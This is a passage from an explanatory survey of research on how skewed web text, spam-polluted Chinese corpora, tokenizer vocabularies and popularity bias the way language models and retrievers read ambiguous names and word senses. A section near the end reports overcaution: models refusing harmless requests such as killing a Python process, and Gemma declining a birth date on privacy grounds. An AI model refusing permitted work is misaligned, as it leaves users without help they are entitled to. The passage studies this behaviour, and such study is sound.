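The distinction between the raw web and search results can matter a great deal. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz (2008) measured the two separately. They counted how often three common symptoms appeared together with two harmless causes and one serious one in a sample of 40 million web pages. They then did the same for the top 100 results from Microsoft's Live Search and from a specialised health site. The table gives the serious cause's share of the mentions of all three causes.

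| Symptom and serious cause | Web sample | Search results | Health site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache: brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches: ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain: heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

Even the web sample overrepresents brain tumours. About one American in 10,000 develops one in a given year, while headaches are extremely common. But most of the exaggeration came from the search engine, which raised the brain tumour's share more than eightfold. Correcting the proportions in the underlying text would not have changed that amplification. The study covers only three symptoms and an early search engine, so its figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

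A search for "headache" is underspecified, even though the word isn't ambiguous, because the person could want to know about tension, caffeine or tumours. White and Horvitz studied 11 months of browsing logs from people who had agreed to share them, looking for sessions in which people went from reading about a common symptom to reading about a serious illness. This shift was associated with the amount of medical content people viewed, alarming terms on the pages they visited, and their own tendency to worry.

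The logs can't show that the pages caused the later searches, and some people may just have been curious. If the pages did prompt some of them, search logs would be a biased measure of intent. Somebody who types "headache", reads about tumours and then types "brain tumour symptoms" adds a search to the logs that they might never have made otherwise.

### Spam in Chinese text

Spam can distort text far more than people's taste for the unusual does. The best measurements come from the Chinese web, where long spam phrases are frequent enough to appear in a model's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 study supplied the "green grass" example, asked 12 native speakers to label the Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. They classed 773 (46.6%) of the tokens with three or more Chinese characters as polluted, including 459 that concerned gambling and 219 that were adult content. Language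 Log quotes a report that more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites.

Other models had far fewer polluted tokens. Using an automated detector, Zhang and colleagues found 118 in the vocabulary of the open multilingual model BLOOM, 17 in DeepSeek-V3's and none in GPT-4's.

"Polluted" here covers anything undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese, including "watch online" and "free video", which many people might type for innocent reasons. The existence of a token for a phrase is also weak evidence that the phrase was widespread. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in the vocabulary of the programming model StarCoder2 to a single document that repeated one string of nonsense.

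Zhang and colleagues tried to infer the contents of GPT-4o's training text from its vocabulary. Frequent tokens tend to enter the vocabulary early, so a token's position roughly indicates its frequency. From the position of a Japanese pornographic actress's name, they estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text. When they mixed such pages into an open dataset at that rate and built a new vocabulary, the name ranked 181,497th, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's. They also estimated that her name was 2.6 times as common as 您好, a polite "hello". The everyday greeting is 你好, so this comparison is less striking than it sounds. More importantly, the method can at best reconstruct the sample OpenAI used to build the vocabulary, which may differ from the training text.

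#### The 2026 audit

In August 2026 the group moved from studying vocabularies to studying the text itself. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 openly available Chinese corpora and six yearly snapshots of the Chinese pages in Common Crawl. Reading terabytes of text was impractical, so they built a vocabulary from a small sample of each corpus, which revealed frequent phrases without a list of banned words. They counted how often each token occurred, then had a language model look at internet search results for each token and assign it to one of six categories, five of them polluted.

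The researchers validated the sampling against a full count. A 0.25% sample recovered 77% of the tokens, estimated the category shares with a relative error of about 4%, and ran 148 times faster. The classifier agreed with expert labels on 97.3% of tokens it had not seen in training. Switching to another search engine or searching from another country changed that figure by about one point at most. Deliberately mislabelling tokens at the classifier's error rate changed the pollution estimates for Common Crawl by no more than 1.6 points.

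The results for the 11 corpora ranged from 0.50% to 83.38%. All of these percentages count only tokens with three or more Chinese characters.

| Corpus | Polluted share of long tokens | Largest polluted category |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38% | Adult content (76.10%) |
| mC4 | 25.41% | Gambling (23.17%) |
| HPLT | 4.95% | Adult content (1.95%) |
| CulturaX | 3.36% | Gambling (2.45%) |
| ChineseWebText | 2.35% | Odd or meaningless phrases (1.73%) |
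| ROOTS | 2.02% | Odd or meaningless phrases (1.79%) |
| Five others | 0.50–0.75% | Odd or meaningless phrases (0.31–0.42%) |

In Common Crawl, the polluted share was 35% in 2021, 62% in 2022, 63% in 2023, 35% in 2024, 38% in 2025 and 79.52% in 2026. Each figure comes from a single February crawl, so some of the swings may reflect which sites each crawl happened to reach.

The audit's percentages count only long tokens, so they leave out most common Chinese words, which have only one or two characters. Its introduction describes 68.72% of the 2026 snapshot as adult content, but that figure is not a share of all Chinese text. The group's earlier study, which used manually verified tokens, estimated that 2.14% of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted, less than a tenth of the audit's 25.41%. The two studies sampled mC4 differently, but the choice of what to count probably explains most of the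 gap.

The percentages also don't measure corpus share as defined earlier, because the audit gives each token one category for all its uses. 老司机, literally "old driver", always counts as adult content because it can mean somebody who shares pornography. 威尼斯人, "Venetian", always counts as gambling because of a casino resort, even on a page about the people of Venice. Finding the corpus share of either reading would require looking at individual uses. The validation couldn't detect this problem, because the experts also gave each token a single category.

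The same method found 413 polluted tokens for English and 76,404 for Chinese. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that English text is cleaner. English spam consists largely of phrases of several words, and the method splits these into separate tokens that look harmless.

### The same word in different corpora

OSCAR and mC4 both derive from Common Crawl, but one is full of pornography and the other of gambling. Of the roughly 107,000 polluted tokens in the 11 corpora, 96% appeared in only one corpus. CulturaX, built by cleaning and combining versions of OSCAR and mC4, had far less pollution than either. Two developers could both train models on Chinese web text that contains very different uses of the same phrase.

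Kilgarriff's model of word senses implies that one sense of an ordinary word usually dominates, but which one depends on the corpus. In Chan and Ng's samples, the financial sense of "interest" made up 14% of the noun's uses in the Brown Corpus and 56% in the Wall Street Journal. Similarly, Gordon and Van Durme point out that which events are over-reported depends on the source. Sports pages over-report matches, and a financial newspaper over-reports something else.

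A training set that combines such sources has no natural corpus share, only the one that its developers' choices produce. If a fraction w of the uses of "interest" comes from the Journal and the rest from Brown, then:

> financial share = 14% + 42% × w

In an equal mixture, 35% of the uses have the financial sense, which becomes the majority only when the Journal supplies more than 86% of the uses. A developer who doubled the amount of financial news to improve a model's business knowledge would also shift how the model reads "interest" by default, perhaps without noticing.

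### Frequent phrases that GPT-4o can't explain

Abundance in the raw text did not simply give GPT-4o a default reading of the polluted tokens, although the theory predicts that a model will associate a phrase found mostly on gambling sites with gambling. The model correctly explained only 43.7% of these tokens, about half its rate for normal ones. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to repeat a token, it succeeded with 54.2% of the polluted ones and 96.0% of the normal ones.

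GPT-4-turbo, an older model, did much better on the same phrases, explaining 72.2% of them and repeating all of them. Its vocabulary has no single token for any of these phrases, so it processes each one as a series of shorter tokens that it learned from other text. GPT-4o's difficulty therefore comes largely from having a single token for each phrase. The phrases were frequent enough to get their own tokens, but this made them harder for the model to handle.

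The explanation test also can't show which meaning GPT-4o gave a phrase, because another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the answers and was instructed to check only whether the explanation matched the phrase. If GPT-4o had explained 青青草 as green grass, DeepSeek-V3 could have marked that correct, although the researchers had classed the token as pornographic.

Zhang and colleagues guess that the phrases were common in the first stage of training but absent from later stages. They add that GPT-4o, given one polluted token, tends to produce others, which could mean that it learned to associate them from spam pages. But Land and Bartolo found that tokens a model has hardly seen end up with similar vectors, so the model might confuse them without having learned a connection.

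Land and Bartolo's tests of many models point to a simpler cause, a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used to train the model. They searched each vocabulary for under-trained tokens, which the model had rarely or never seen in training, and confirmed them by checking whether the model could repeat them. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for both purposes, had 10 confirmed cases, and the closely related Pythia had 14. OLMo, which uses the same vocabulary but different training text, had 178. Because OLMo's training data is public, they could also compare their measure with the actual token counts, and the two matched closely.

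On this account, the spam phrases were plentiful in the text OpenAI used to build GPT-4o's vocabulary but scarce in the model's training text, perhaps because OpenAI had filtered the text in between. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation gives this some support. It reports that OpenAI filtered harmful content from the first-stage training text of two later open models, which use an extended version of GPT-4o's vocabulary. But that filter mainly targeted dangerous biological knowledge, so it may not have removed gambling advertisements.

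Any filtering was probably incomplete. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* argues that GPT-5 was trained on phrases from adult websites. Part of its analysis relies on the size of the vectors that the open models assign to tokens, but a commenter objected that many other factors affect this size. Zhang and colleagues' audit notes that users have also reported gambling phrases in the output of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

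Testing a model partway through training could distinguish the two explanations. If later training caused the failure, the model should be able to repeat the phrases at the end of the first stage but not afterwards. If the phrases were scarce from the start, it should fail at both points. OpenAI has not released intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but researchers could run this test on an open model by including spam tokens in its vocabulary and controlling the amount of spam in its training data at each stage.

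Neither explanation applies to a rare meaning of a common word. "Nun" and "interest" appear throughout the text that survives filtering, so a model has many chances to learn how they are used there, including any imbalance between their meanings.

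## Controlled tests of language models

To test whether an imbalance in text changes how models interpret requests, researchers have given trained models ambiguous names and checked which meaning the models used in their answers. They have also trained models on artificial text in which they controlled how often each meaning appeared, which is the only way to show that frequency causes the errors.

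### Names that are also companies

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested whether models that know both readings of a name can pick the right one. Their 49 test cases were company names that also refer to an animal, fruit, mythological figure, person, place or abstract idea, such as Jaguar, Apple, Nike, Boeing, Patagonia and Triumph. Amazon appears twice, as a figure from Greek myth and as a place. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Mixtral, Mistral and Gemma. There were four studies:

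1. **Knowing.** The researchers asked about each reading explicitly ("Tell me about a company called Apple") and kept only the names for which every model could describe both readings.
2. **Preference.** They gave each model a list of names, such as all the animals, and asked it to group them by what they had in common. The grouping showed which reading the model preferred. All six models preferred the ordinary reading for animals and fruits and the company reading for people and places. Preferences varied for mythological and abstract names.
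3. **Applying.** They asked for a property that was meant to fit only one reading, such as a founding year or a date of birth. They did this once with the bare name and once with its type ("the company Apple"). They scored only the reading, so a wrong date for the right Boeing counted as correct.
4. **Checking.** They asked each model to confirm the facts it had just given.

The table shows how often the models applied the correct reading.

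| Correct reading | Bare name | Type named |
|---|---|---|
| The one the model preferred | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The alternative | 74.5% | 85.1% |

The models did worse when a question called for a reading other than their default, even though they could describe that reading. This is overshadowing rather than just a poor default, because a phrase like "date of birth" is a clue that the question is about a person.

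When asked for the gender of Amazon, five of the six models missed the mythological reading. Mixtral replied that a company has no gender. All six got it right when the question called Amazon a mythological character. None of the models took "Provide the date of birth for Boeing" to be about a person, and only two did when the question said "a person Boeing". But Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 both gave a birth date when asked about William E. Boeing, so they could supply one but didn't when given only the surname.

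The checking study found further inconsistencies. GPT-3.5 answered that December 5, 1901 was not Walt Disney's date of birth, then gave that day as the date he was born. Llama 3 was the most consistent, confirming over 80% of its answers. Mistral failed to confirm over 30% of its answers about preferred readings and 60% of those about alternatives.

#### Whether popularity explains the errors

Sedova and colleagues think models tend to use the readings that appeared more often in their training text. They couldn't count how often each reading appeared, so they used Wikipedia page views instead. The company Amazon had 38.7 million views and the mythological Amazons had 5.1 million. Boeing the company had about 16 times as many views as its founder.

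Their figures for individual names broadly fit this explanation. In the 29 cases where the page for the non-company reading had more views than the company's, the models correctly applied that reading to the bare name 80% of the time. In the 18 cases where the company's page had more views, they did so 48% of the time. (The other two cases lack a view count.) However, page views measure what people choose to read, which is arguably closer to intent share than to corpus share, so a correlation with page views can't show that the training text is responsible.

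The models didn't always choose the meaning with more views. The animal jaguar had more views than the car maker, 11.9 million against 8.0 million, but no model took "Provide the speed for Jaguar" to be about the animal. Cars have speeds too, so the question may have been ambiguous. The soap company Dove had 3,796 views and the bird 4.2 million, but all six models chose the company when asked for a founding year. The mention of a founding year was evidently a strong enough clue to outweigh the bird's roughly thousandfold lead in views.

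Every case compares a company with something else, so the clues for the two readings differ in strength. Part of the gap between preferred and alternative readings may come from asking for a founding year in one question and a speed in the other. The measure of preference is also imperfect, because a list containing a penguin, a fox and a lynx already suggests animals. Asking for a person's birth date using only a surname shared by two famous people would show the default more clearly, since the clue would fit both equally well.

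#### Newer models

The six models date from 2022 to 2024, and no known study repeats the test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), which asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect human names and label their type. The models were more likely to label names as "location" if they resembled places and as "organisation" if they resembled organisations. They often failed to detect names that resembled minerals, bacteria or syndromes. Type confusion therefore persists in newer models, but the study doesn't show whether popularity causes it.

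In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user with one reading in mind ask GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ambiguous questions. They describe a "default entity trap", in which a model assumes the globally dominant reading, such as the American version of something rather than the British one, or a film rather than a radio programme. They found this pattern by reading conversations and don't report how common it was.

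On general-knowledge questions, 30.5% of Claude's conversations and 31.8% of GPT's were free of wrong assumptions and unnecessary clarifying questions. The researchers tested each of 1,142 questions once for every reading, for a total of 3,649 conversations, so a model that always gave the same first answer to a question could be right at the first attempt in only about 31% of them. A model that guesses instead of asking should therefore score near 31%, whether or not it favours popular readings.

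Popularity also seems to affect how models choose between answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models on multiple-choice questions, varying the popularity of the options while keeping the question and the correct answer fixed. In one case, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the famous Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. Changing the options gives better evidence that popularity has an effect than comparing existing names does, although the models were choosing between competing answers rather than between readings of one name.

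Under the adversarial conditions, in which the wrong options were famous, the correlation between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option was −0.89. Part of this correlation presumably comes from the test design, because any wrong choice was also a popular one.

Models can also fail to apply what they know when names aren't ambiguous. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models asked to rank entities, for example by population, often failed to use their own numerical knowledge. The possible shortcuts it examined included the entities' popularity and their order in the prompt.

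### The law of knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied Chinese tokens, controlled the training text directly in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. They consider prompts that share most of their words but have different correct answers. In their opening example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un. It answered as if "singer" weren't in the prompt, because "North Korea" had overshadowed it.

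They relate such errors to three quantities:

- *Relative popularity*, P = m/n, compares the number of training statements with the common answer (m) to the number with the rare answer (n).
- *Relative length*, L, is the number of tokens in the whole prompt divided by the number in the part that distinguishes it. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens, and only "singer" distinguishes it, so L is 7.
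- *Model size*, S, is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

The error rate, R, starts from how often a model gives the common answer when the rare one is correct. The researchers divide this by how often the model gives the common answer when it is correct, to allow for models that haven't learned it well. If those frequencies are 40% and 80%, for example, R is 50%. They found that R followed three formulas, each fitted while holding the other two quantities constant:

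> R = α log(P/P₀)
>
> R = β log(L/L₀)
>
> R = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and the values marked ₀ are constants estimated from the results. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the ratio raises the error rate by the same amount, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. The formulas can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without limit and an error rate can't exceed 100%.

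#### Models trained on controlled text

To fit the formulas, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained models from scratch on sentences of randomly chosen tokens, with popularity ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. Because the tokens had no meaning, the models could not use outside knowledge about which answer was more plausible.

A skewed prior alone does not explain this result. In these sentences, the distinguishing token determines the right answer, so a system that applied Bayes' rule correctly would follow it even if the common answer were 100 times as frequent. The trained models had a skewed prior and also gave the token too little weight.

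The researchers then fine-tuned existing models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on made-up facts in ordinary English. In one set, five questions about where an event took place had the answer Dubai, and a sixth had the answer Istanbul. The formulas fitted to random tokens predicted the new error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%. If the predicted rate was 50%, an error of that size would put the actual rate at about 46% or 54%.

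#### Models trained on ordinary text

The evidence from ordinary pretrained models is much weaker. Zhang, Li and colleagues used OLMo because its public training text let them count how often two descriptions occurred together. When they asked OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, it listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men, among its answers. The training text mentioned the dominant combination of descriptions 431 times and the requested combination zero times. The other examples, such as male nurses and black scientists, followed the same pattern. But the researchers present only five prompts, and they compared existing frequencies without changing any.

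GPT-4o's training text isn't public, so researchers could vary only the length of the prompt. They described a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat is already dead when it goes into the box, then asked for the chance of finding it alive. GPT-4o answered 0% when the question was short and 50% when it included a longer description of the box. The longer version may have misled the model because it more closely resembled the famous thought experiment, rather than because it was longer.

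None of these experiments tested a name with two meanings, but a request about "Velmouth harbour" has a similar structure. "Velmouth" appears in requests about both the film and the town, and "harbour" helps to distinguish them. If the law applies here too, "harbour" should have less influence in a long request than in a short one, which would be easy to test.

### Reducing the influence of the common answer

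Zhang, Li and colleagues also propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a model chooses its next token and needs no further training. It hides one token of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it, to find a token that the model is neglecting. It then scores the possible next tokens roughly as follows:

> score = log p(next token | full prompt) − log p(next token | prompt without the neglected token)

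Suppose a model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 60% and a particular singer 20%, but gives them 80% and 5% when the word "singer" is hidden. Including the word multiplies Kim's probability by 0.75 and the singer's by 4, so the method chooses the singer. In Bayesian terms, it removes the prior and keeps the evidence from the neglected word.

The researchers tested CoDA on two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

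| Test | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, CoDA | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing, random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |
| Overshadowing, dates of events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| NQ-Swap, where the prompt contradicts a remembered fact | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| MemoTrap, proverbs with an unusual ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |

The improvements are substantial, but the models still got more than half the answers wrong on three of the four tests. The paper's headline gains of 27.9 percentage points on the overshadowing tests, 18.3 on NQ-Swap and 13.1 on MemoTrap are the best single results for each. On the other three parts of MemoTrap, the gains were between 5.5 and 9.2 points. CoDA also helped less as relative popularity and length increased, which is when overshadowing was worst.

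The method could help when someone adds a clarifying word to an ambiguous name and the model neglects it. It can't help if the request is only "Velmouth", which includes no clarifying word. Ignoring the prior completely could also be a mistake if most users intend the popular reading.

### How overshadowing changes during training

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked how overshadowing changed during training. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-token sentences and tested them after each pass through the data. Overshadowing often rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero.

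They attribute this to how much each kind of statement contributes to the training loss. At first, the model gets everything wrong, and the common statements account for most of the loss because there are more of them, so the model learns those first. Once it has, the rare statements make up more of the remaining loss, and training starts to correct the errors on them too.

Huang and colleagues' experiments complicate the law's claim that larger models overshadow more. Larger models began overshadowing earlier but also recovered faster, so a comparison between a large and a small model depends on when training stops. Larger datasets also led to earlier overshadowing, but recovery was slower because there were more rare statements to learn. Huang and colleagues suggest that commercial models don't recover fully for the same reason. They are extrapolating from datasets of at most 26 million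 tokens, while commercial models train on trillions.

Surprisingly, a higher popularity ratio also led to quicker recovery. This doesn't mean that rarity is harmless, because with the dataset size fixed, a higher ratio left fewer rare statements for the model to learn.

#### Inside the model

Huang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible, focusing on attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. To find the important connections, they compared the model's internal activity on two matching prompts, one with the rare answer and one with the common answer. They then estimated how much each connection helped the model distinguish the two and discarded the weakest. The remaining connections are called a *circuit*.

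As models recovered from overshadowing, attention heads that attended strongly to the distinguishing token appeared in the circuit. Some of these heads disappeared when overshadowing got worse. In one example, a head in layer 5 passed information about the distinguishing token to the next component, and the correct answer overtook the common one at that layer.

This suggests that keeping only the connections that best separate the two answers could remedy the problem. Huang and colleagues give an example from a fine-tuned model with 410 million parameters. The full model gave the common answer to a prompt, while the pruned circuit gave the correct one. They leave systematic evaluation to future work, so there is no success rate to compare with CoDA's.

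### Rare senses in translation

Translation is a useful test of word senses because the translator often has to choose one. In Spanish, for example, "spring" becomes *primavera* for the season, *manantial* for a source of water and *muelle* for a metal coil.

Campolungo, Martelli and colleagues (2022) introduced DiBiMT, a manually compiled benchmark of how translation systems handle ambiguous nouns and verbs. They tested commercial systems, including Google Translate and DeepL, and open systems on translation between English and Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) summarises the result as a bias against infrequent senses and against the senses of words with many meanings. In the expanded study, *DiBiMT* (2025), Martelli, Perrella and colleagues report that systems still struggle with ambiguous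 words, "especially when these express infrequent meanings".

A system may make these errors because it has rarely seen a word's less common meaning and doesn't know how to translate it, rather than because it prefers the more common one. Sedova and colleagues dealt with the same problem by first checking that models knew both meanings. A translation test could check whether the system can translate the rare meaning when the sentence makes it unmistakable, and whether its mistakes are usually translations of the common meaning.

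Other words in the sentence can also cause a mistranslation. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (2020) calls a word an *attractor* if it occurs alongside a particular sense in the training data. It measures how strongly each word in a sentence is associated with a sense and averages the results. A sentence about a mattress spring that also mentions April and flowers might therefore score highly for the season. This approach uses counts from the training text itself, and Sedova and colleagues lacked such counts. A system can miss a sense that is common overall if the surrounding words are associated with a different one.

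The 2026 study of "may" and "must", described earlier, found that Pythia models did far worse on the infrequent senses. Models with more parameters seem to be better at choosing senses in general, according to a 2025 finding by Yae and colleagues cited in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026). But an overall score can hide weakness on rare senses, because a typical sample of text contains few of them.

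### Representation or prediction

A model that chooses the wrong sense may have failed to represent the right one, or may have represented it but not used it. Scott and colleagues provide some evidence on this from GPT-2 Small, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They compared sentences that used the same word in different senses. The words had either unrelated meanings, like "bank", or meanings that had drifted apart, like "mouse".

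In each model, the word's vectors in the two sentences moved apart in the middle layers and partly back together in the later ones. In Qwen, the median cosine distance for words with unrelated meanings was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. But the model's predictions of the next token grew more and more different all the way to the end.

To check whether the late vectors still carried the distinction, the researchers took the word's vector from one sentence and inserted it into the other. In the late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens then matched those for the sentence the vector came from. In the early layers, the figure for words with unrelated meanings was 23% to 34%. The late vectors therefore still contained information that affected the output, even though cosine distance made them look more alike.

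The study by Scott and colleagues provides little evidence about why models choose the wrong sense. They kept only pairs for which the model's predictions already differed clearly, which would exclude cases where the model treated both uses alike. They also didn't compare frequent and infrequent senses, and their sentences were meant to make the meaning clear, so the study doesn't measure which sense a model assumes by default.

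Another problem is that some sentence pairs, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", are identical up to the ambiguous word. These models process text from left to right, so the vector for "pen" can't reflect the words after it. Other pairs differ before the ambiguous word in ways unrelated to its meaning. The researchers checked that changing a word's position produced smaller differences than changing its sense, but that doesn't rule out the effect of every difference in the preceding text. The finding that late vectors determine the next token is also unsurprising, since the model computes its prediction from the last vector.

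The same technique could be more informative on sentences that a model gets wrong. Researchers could take the vector for a rare sense from a sentence the model understands and insert it into one it misreads. If the answer became correct, the model had probably failed to form the right representation. If the answer stayed wrong, later layers had more likely failed to use the representation correctly. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the model fails to form the representation, since overshadowing was worse when attention to the distinguishing token was low, but their sentences were random tokens.

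### Refusals triggered by alarming words

Some models refuse harmless requests that contain a word with an alarming sense, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). XSTest, published by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, tests for this behaviour with 250 safe prompts. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't do well by answering everything. The 2025 benchmark FalseReject found that unnecessary refusals were still a problem across 29 models.

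A refusal like this could be a case of skew. If "kill" usually refers to violence in web text, a model might assume that meaning, misread the request, and refuse. But safety training could produce the same refusal even if the model understands that the user wants to stop a program. Developers train models on harmful requests paired with refusals. If nearly all the examples containing "kill" end in a refusal, a model can reduce its training loss by refusing whenever the word appears. The imbalance would then be in the safety examples.

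Some errors that look like overshadowing may result from training models to protect personal information, and Sedova and colleagues' results offer some evidence for this. Gemma gave a date of birth for "Versace" but declined, citing privacy laws, when asked about "a person Versace". It had already interpreted the name as a person, so the refusal can't have come from reading it as the fashion company. Adding the type usually helped, but for people it lowered the success rate from 62% to 57%. For every other type, at least 95% of non-company readings were correct.

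XSTest also points to the later stages of development. Llama 2 refused fewer of the safe prompts when Röttger and colleagues removed the safety instructions its developer had supplied, even though the web text it had learned from was the same. This isn't decisive, because instructions to be careful could also make a model act on a misreading it would otherwise have ignored.

An experiment with an invented word could separate the effect of how common each meaning is from the effect of safety training. Suppose "blick" can mean either to close a program or to poison somebody. Researchers could train copies of the same model on text in which "blick" means "poison" in either 10% or 90% of uses. They would then train half of each group on safety examples in which every request with "blick" is harmful, and the other half on a mixture of harmful requests and harmless ones with helpful answers. They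 would ask each copy to blick a program and, separately, to explain what that request means.

| Test | If web frequency is the cause | If safety training is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the poisoning sense from 10% to 90% of the text | Many more refusals | Little change in refusals |
| Add harmless requests to the safety examples | Little change in refusals | Many fewer refusals |
| Ask for the meaning before safety training | The model often describes poisoning | The model describes closing a program |
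| Ask for the meaning after a refusal | The model often describes poisoning | The model describes closing a program |

Both causes could contribute, and training models with both, either one, or neither would show whether they reinforce each other. Testing real words like "kill" on the published intermediate versions of Olmo 3 would take less computing. If the model explains "kill a process" correctly at every stage but starts refusing such requests only after a particular one, the training in that stage is the likely cause of the refusals.

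## Controlled tests of retrieval and entity linking

When an assistant searches before it answers, the pages it retrieves can determine what a name is taken to mean before the language model writes anything. Researchers have tested retrieval separately, mostly with questions that contain a name shared by several things and a clue to which one is meant. In "What is the record label of Apple?", for example, the words "record label" indicate that Apple is a band, so a retriever fails if it returns pages about the technology company.

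### How documents get their scores

Sparse retrievers compare words, and the best-known formula for doing so, BM25, works roughly like this:

> score = sum, over the query's words, of (how rare the word is) × (how often the document uses it)

Each repetition of a word adds less to a document's score than the one before, and the formula lowers the scores of long documents. With common settings, a name that appears ten times in a document of average length adds about twice as much to the score as a name that appears once.

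BM25 doesn't use popularity in its scoring, but a popular reading can still dominate the results because more indexed pages are about it. In the earlier example, 18 of the 26 passages that mentioned Velmouth's harbour were about the film. If BM25 ranks those 26 first and scores them about equally, roughly seven of the first ten results will be about the film.

A dense retriever compares the query's vector with each document's, usually by taking their dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers). Its developers train it on pairs of questions and passages, raising the score of the passage that answers the question and lowering the scores of others. This training can bias the retriever toward well-known subjects if most of the pairs concern them. The vectors can also carry a bias from earlier training, because the retriever usually starts as a language model trained on text that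 covers well-known subjects more than obscure ones.

In *Automatic Creation of Named Entity Recognition Datasets by Querying Phrase Representations*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2022) gave very open queries, such as "Which politician?", "Which city?" and "Which band?", to a dense retriever that returns phrases from Wikipedia. David Cameron, Beijing and the Beatles were among the most frequent names in the first 1,000 phrases. Wikipedia mentions the Beatles far more often than most bands, so the number of mentions in the index may have contributed to the result as well as the vectors.

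Many systems add a reranker, which rescores the retriever's short list, typically by processing the query and each document together. It can connect "record label" with "rock band" more reliably than a comparison of separately computed vectors can. But it can't recover a page the retriever left out, and a language model used as a reranker adds its own biases toward certain readings of the query.

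Web search engines also use links and clicks, which favour pages that are already popular. Entity linkers often use popularity explicitly. According to Provatorova and colleagues, they typically combine how well each candidate fits the surrounding text with how common it is overall.

### Namesakes in the AmbER sets

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* introduced the AmbER sets, groups of queries about people or things that share a name. The researchers built them automatically:

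1. They searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for names with several entries. One collection contains only people, and the other contains things such as films, songs and companies.
2. They ranked the namesakes by Wikipedia page views in October 2019. The most viewed became the "head" and the rest the "tail". They dropped groups in which the head's lead was under 10%.
3. They kept only facts that could tell the namesakes apart. If two people called Abe Lincoln both had a sport listed, a question about sport was no use.
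4. They put the facts into templates such as "What is the record label of [name]?" and checked that the answer appeared near the start of the right Wikipedia article.

This gave them 7,330 names and about 79,000 queries, divided between question answering, fact checking and slot filling (completing a database entry). They tested a sparse retriever (TF-IDF), a dense retriever (DPR) and two entity linkers (BLINK and Bootleg), which rank articles by the entities they detect in the query. The table shows how often each of the four ranked the right article first when the query was a question.

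| Retriever | People: head | People: tail | Things: head | Things: tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 21.7% | 5.4% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 49.2% | 22.2% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 44.7% | 24.9% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 69.5% | 49.3% |

Every retriever did worse on the less popular namesakes, and the difference tended to grow with the gap in page views. Even Bootleg got every question about a name right for only 36% of people's names and 29% of other names.

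The question about Apple's record label belongs to the second collection. The right article is about a British rock band that recorded for Page One, but Kim and colleagues report that the retrievers returned documents about the technology company. The researchers suggest that TF-IDF favours popular subjects because their articles are longer and repeat the name more often. In a dense retriever, "Apple" may pull the question's vector towards technology if the model's training data contained little about the band. "Record label" is also a weaker clue than it seems, because Apple Records, the Beatles' company, is a record label too.

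Only some of the errors were confusions between namesakes. The researchers counted how often an article about a namesake in the same group outranked the right one. For questions about less popular people, this happened 76.1% of the time with TF-IDF but only 27.0% with DPR. DPR put the right article first just 7.9% of the time, so it failed on about 65% of these questions even though no listed namesake outranked the right article. DPR was evidently poor at finding obscure people whether or not they had a famous namesake.

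The form of the query could also matter more than popularity. Bootleg ranked the right article first for 59.8% of the questions about things, but for only 3.5% of the fact-checking claims based on the same facts.

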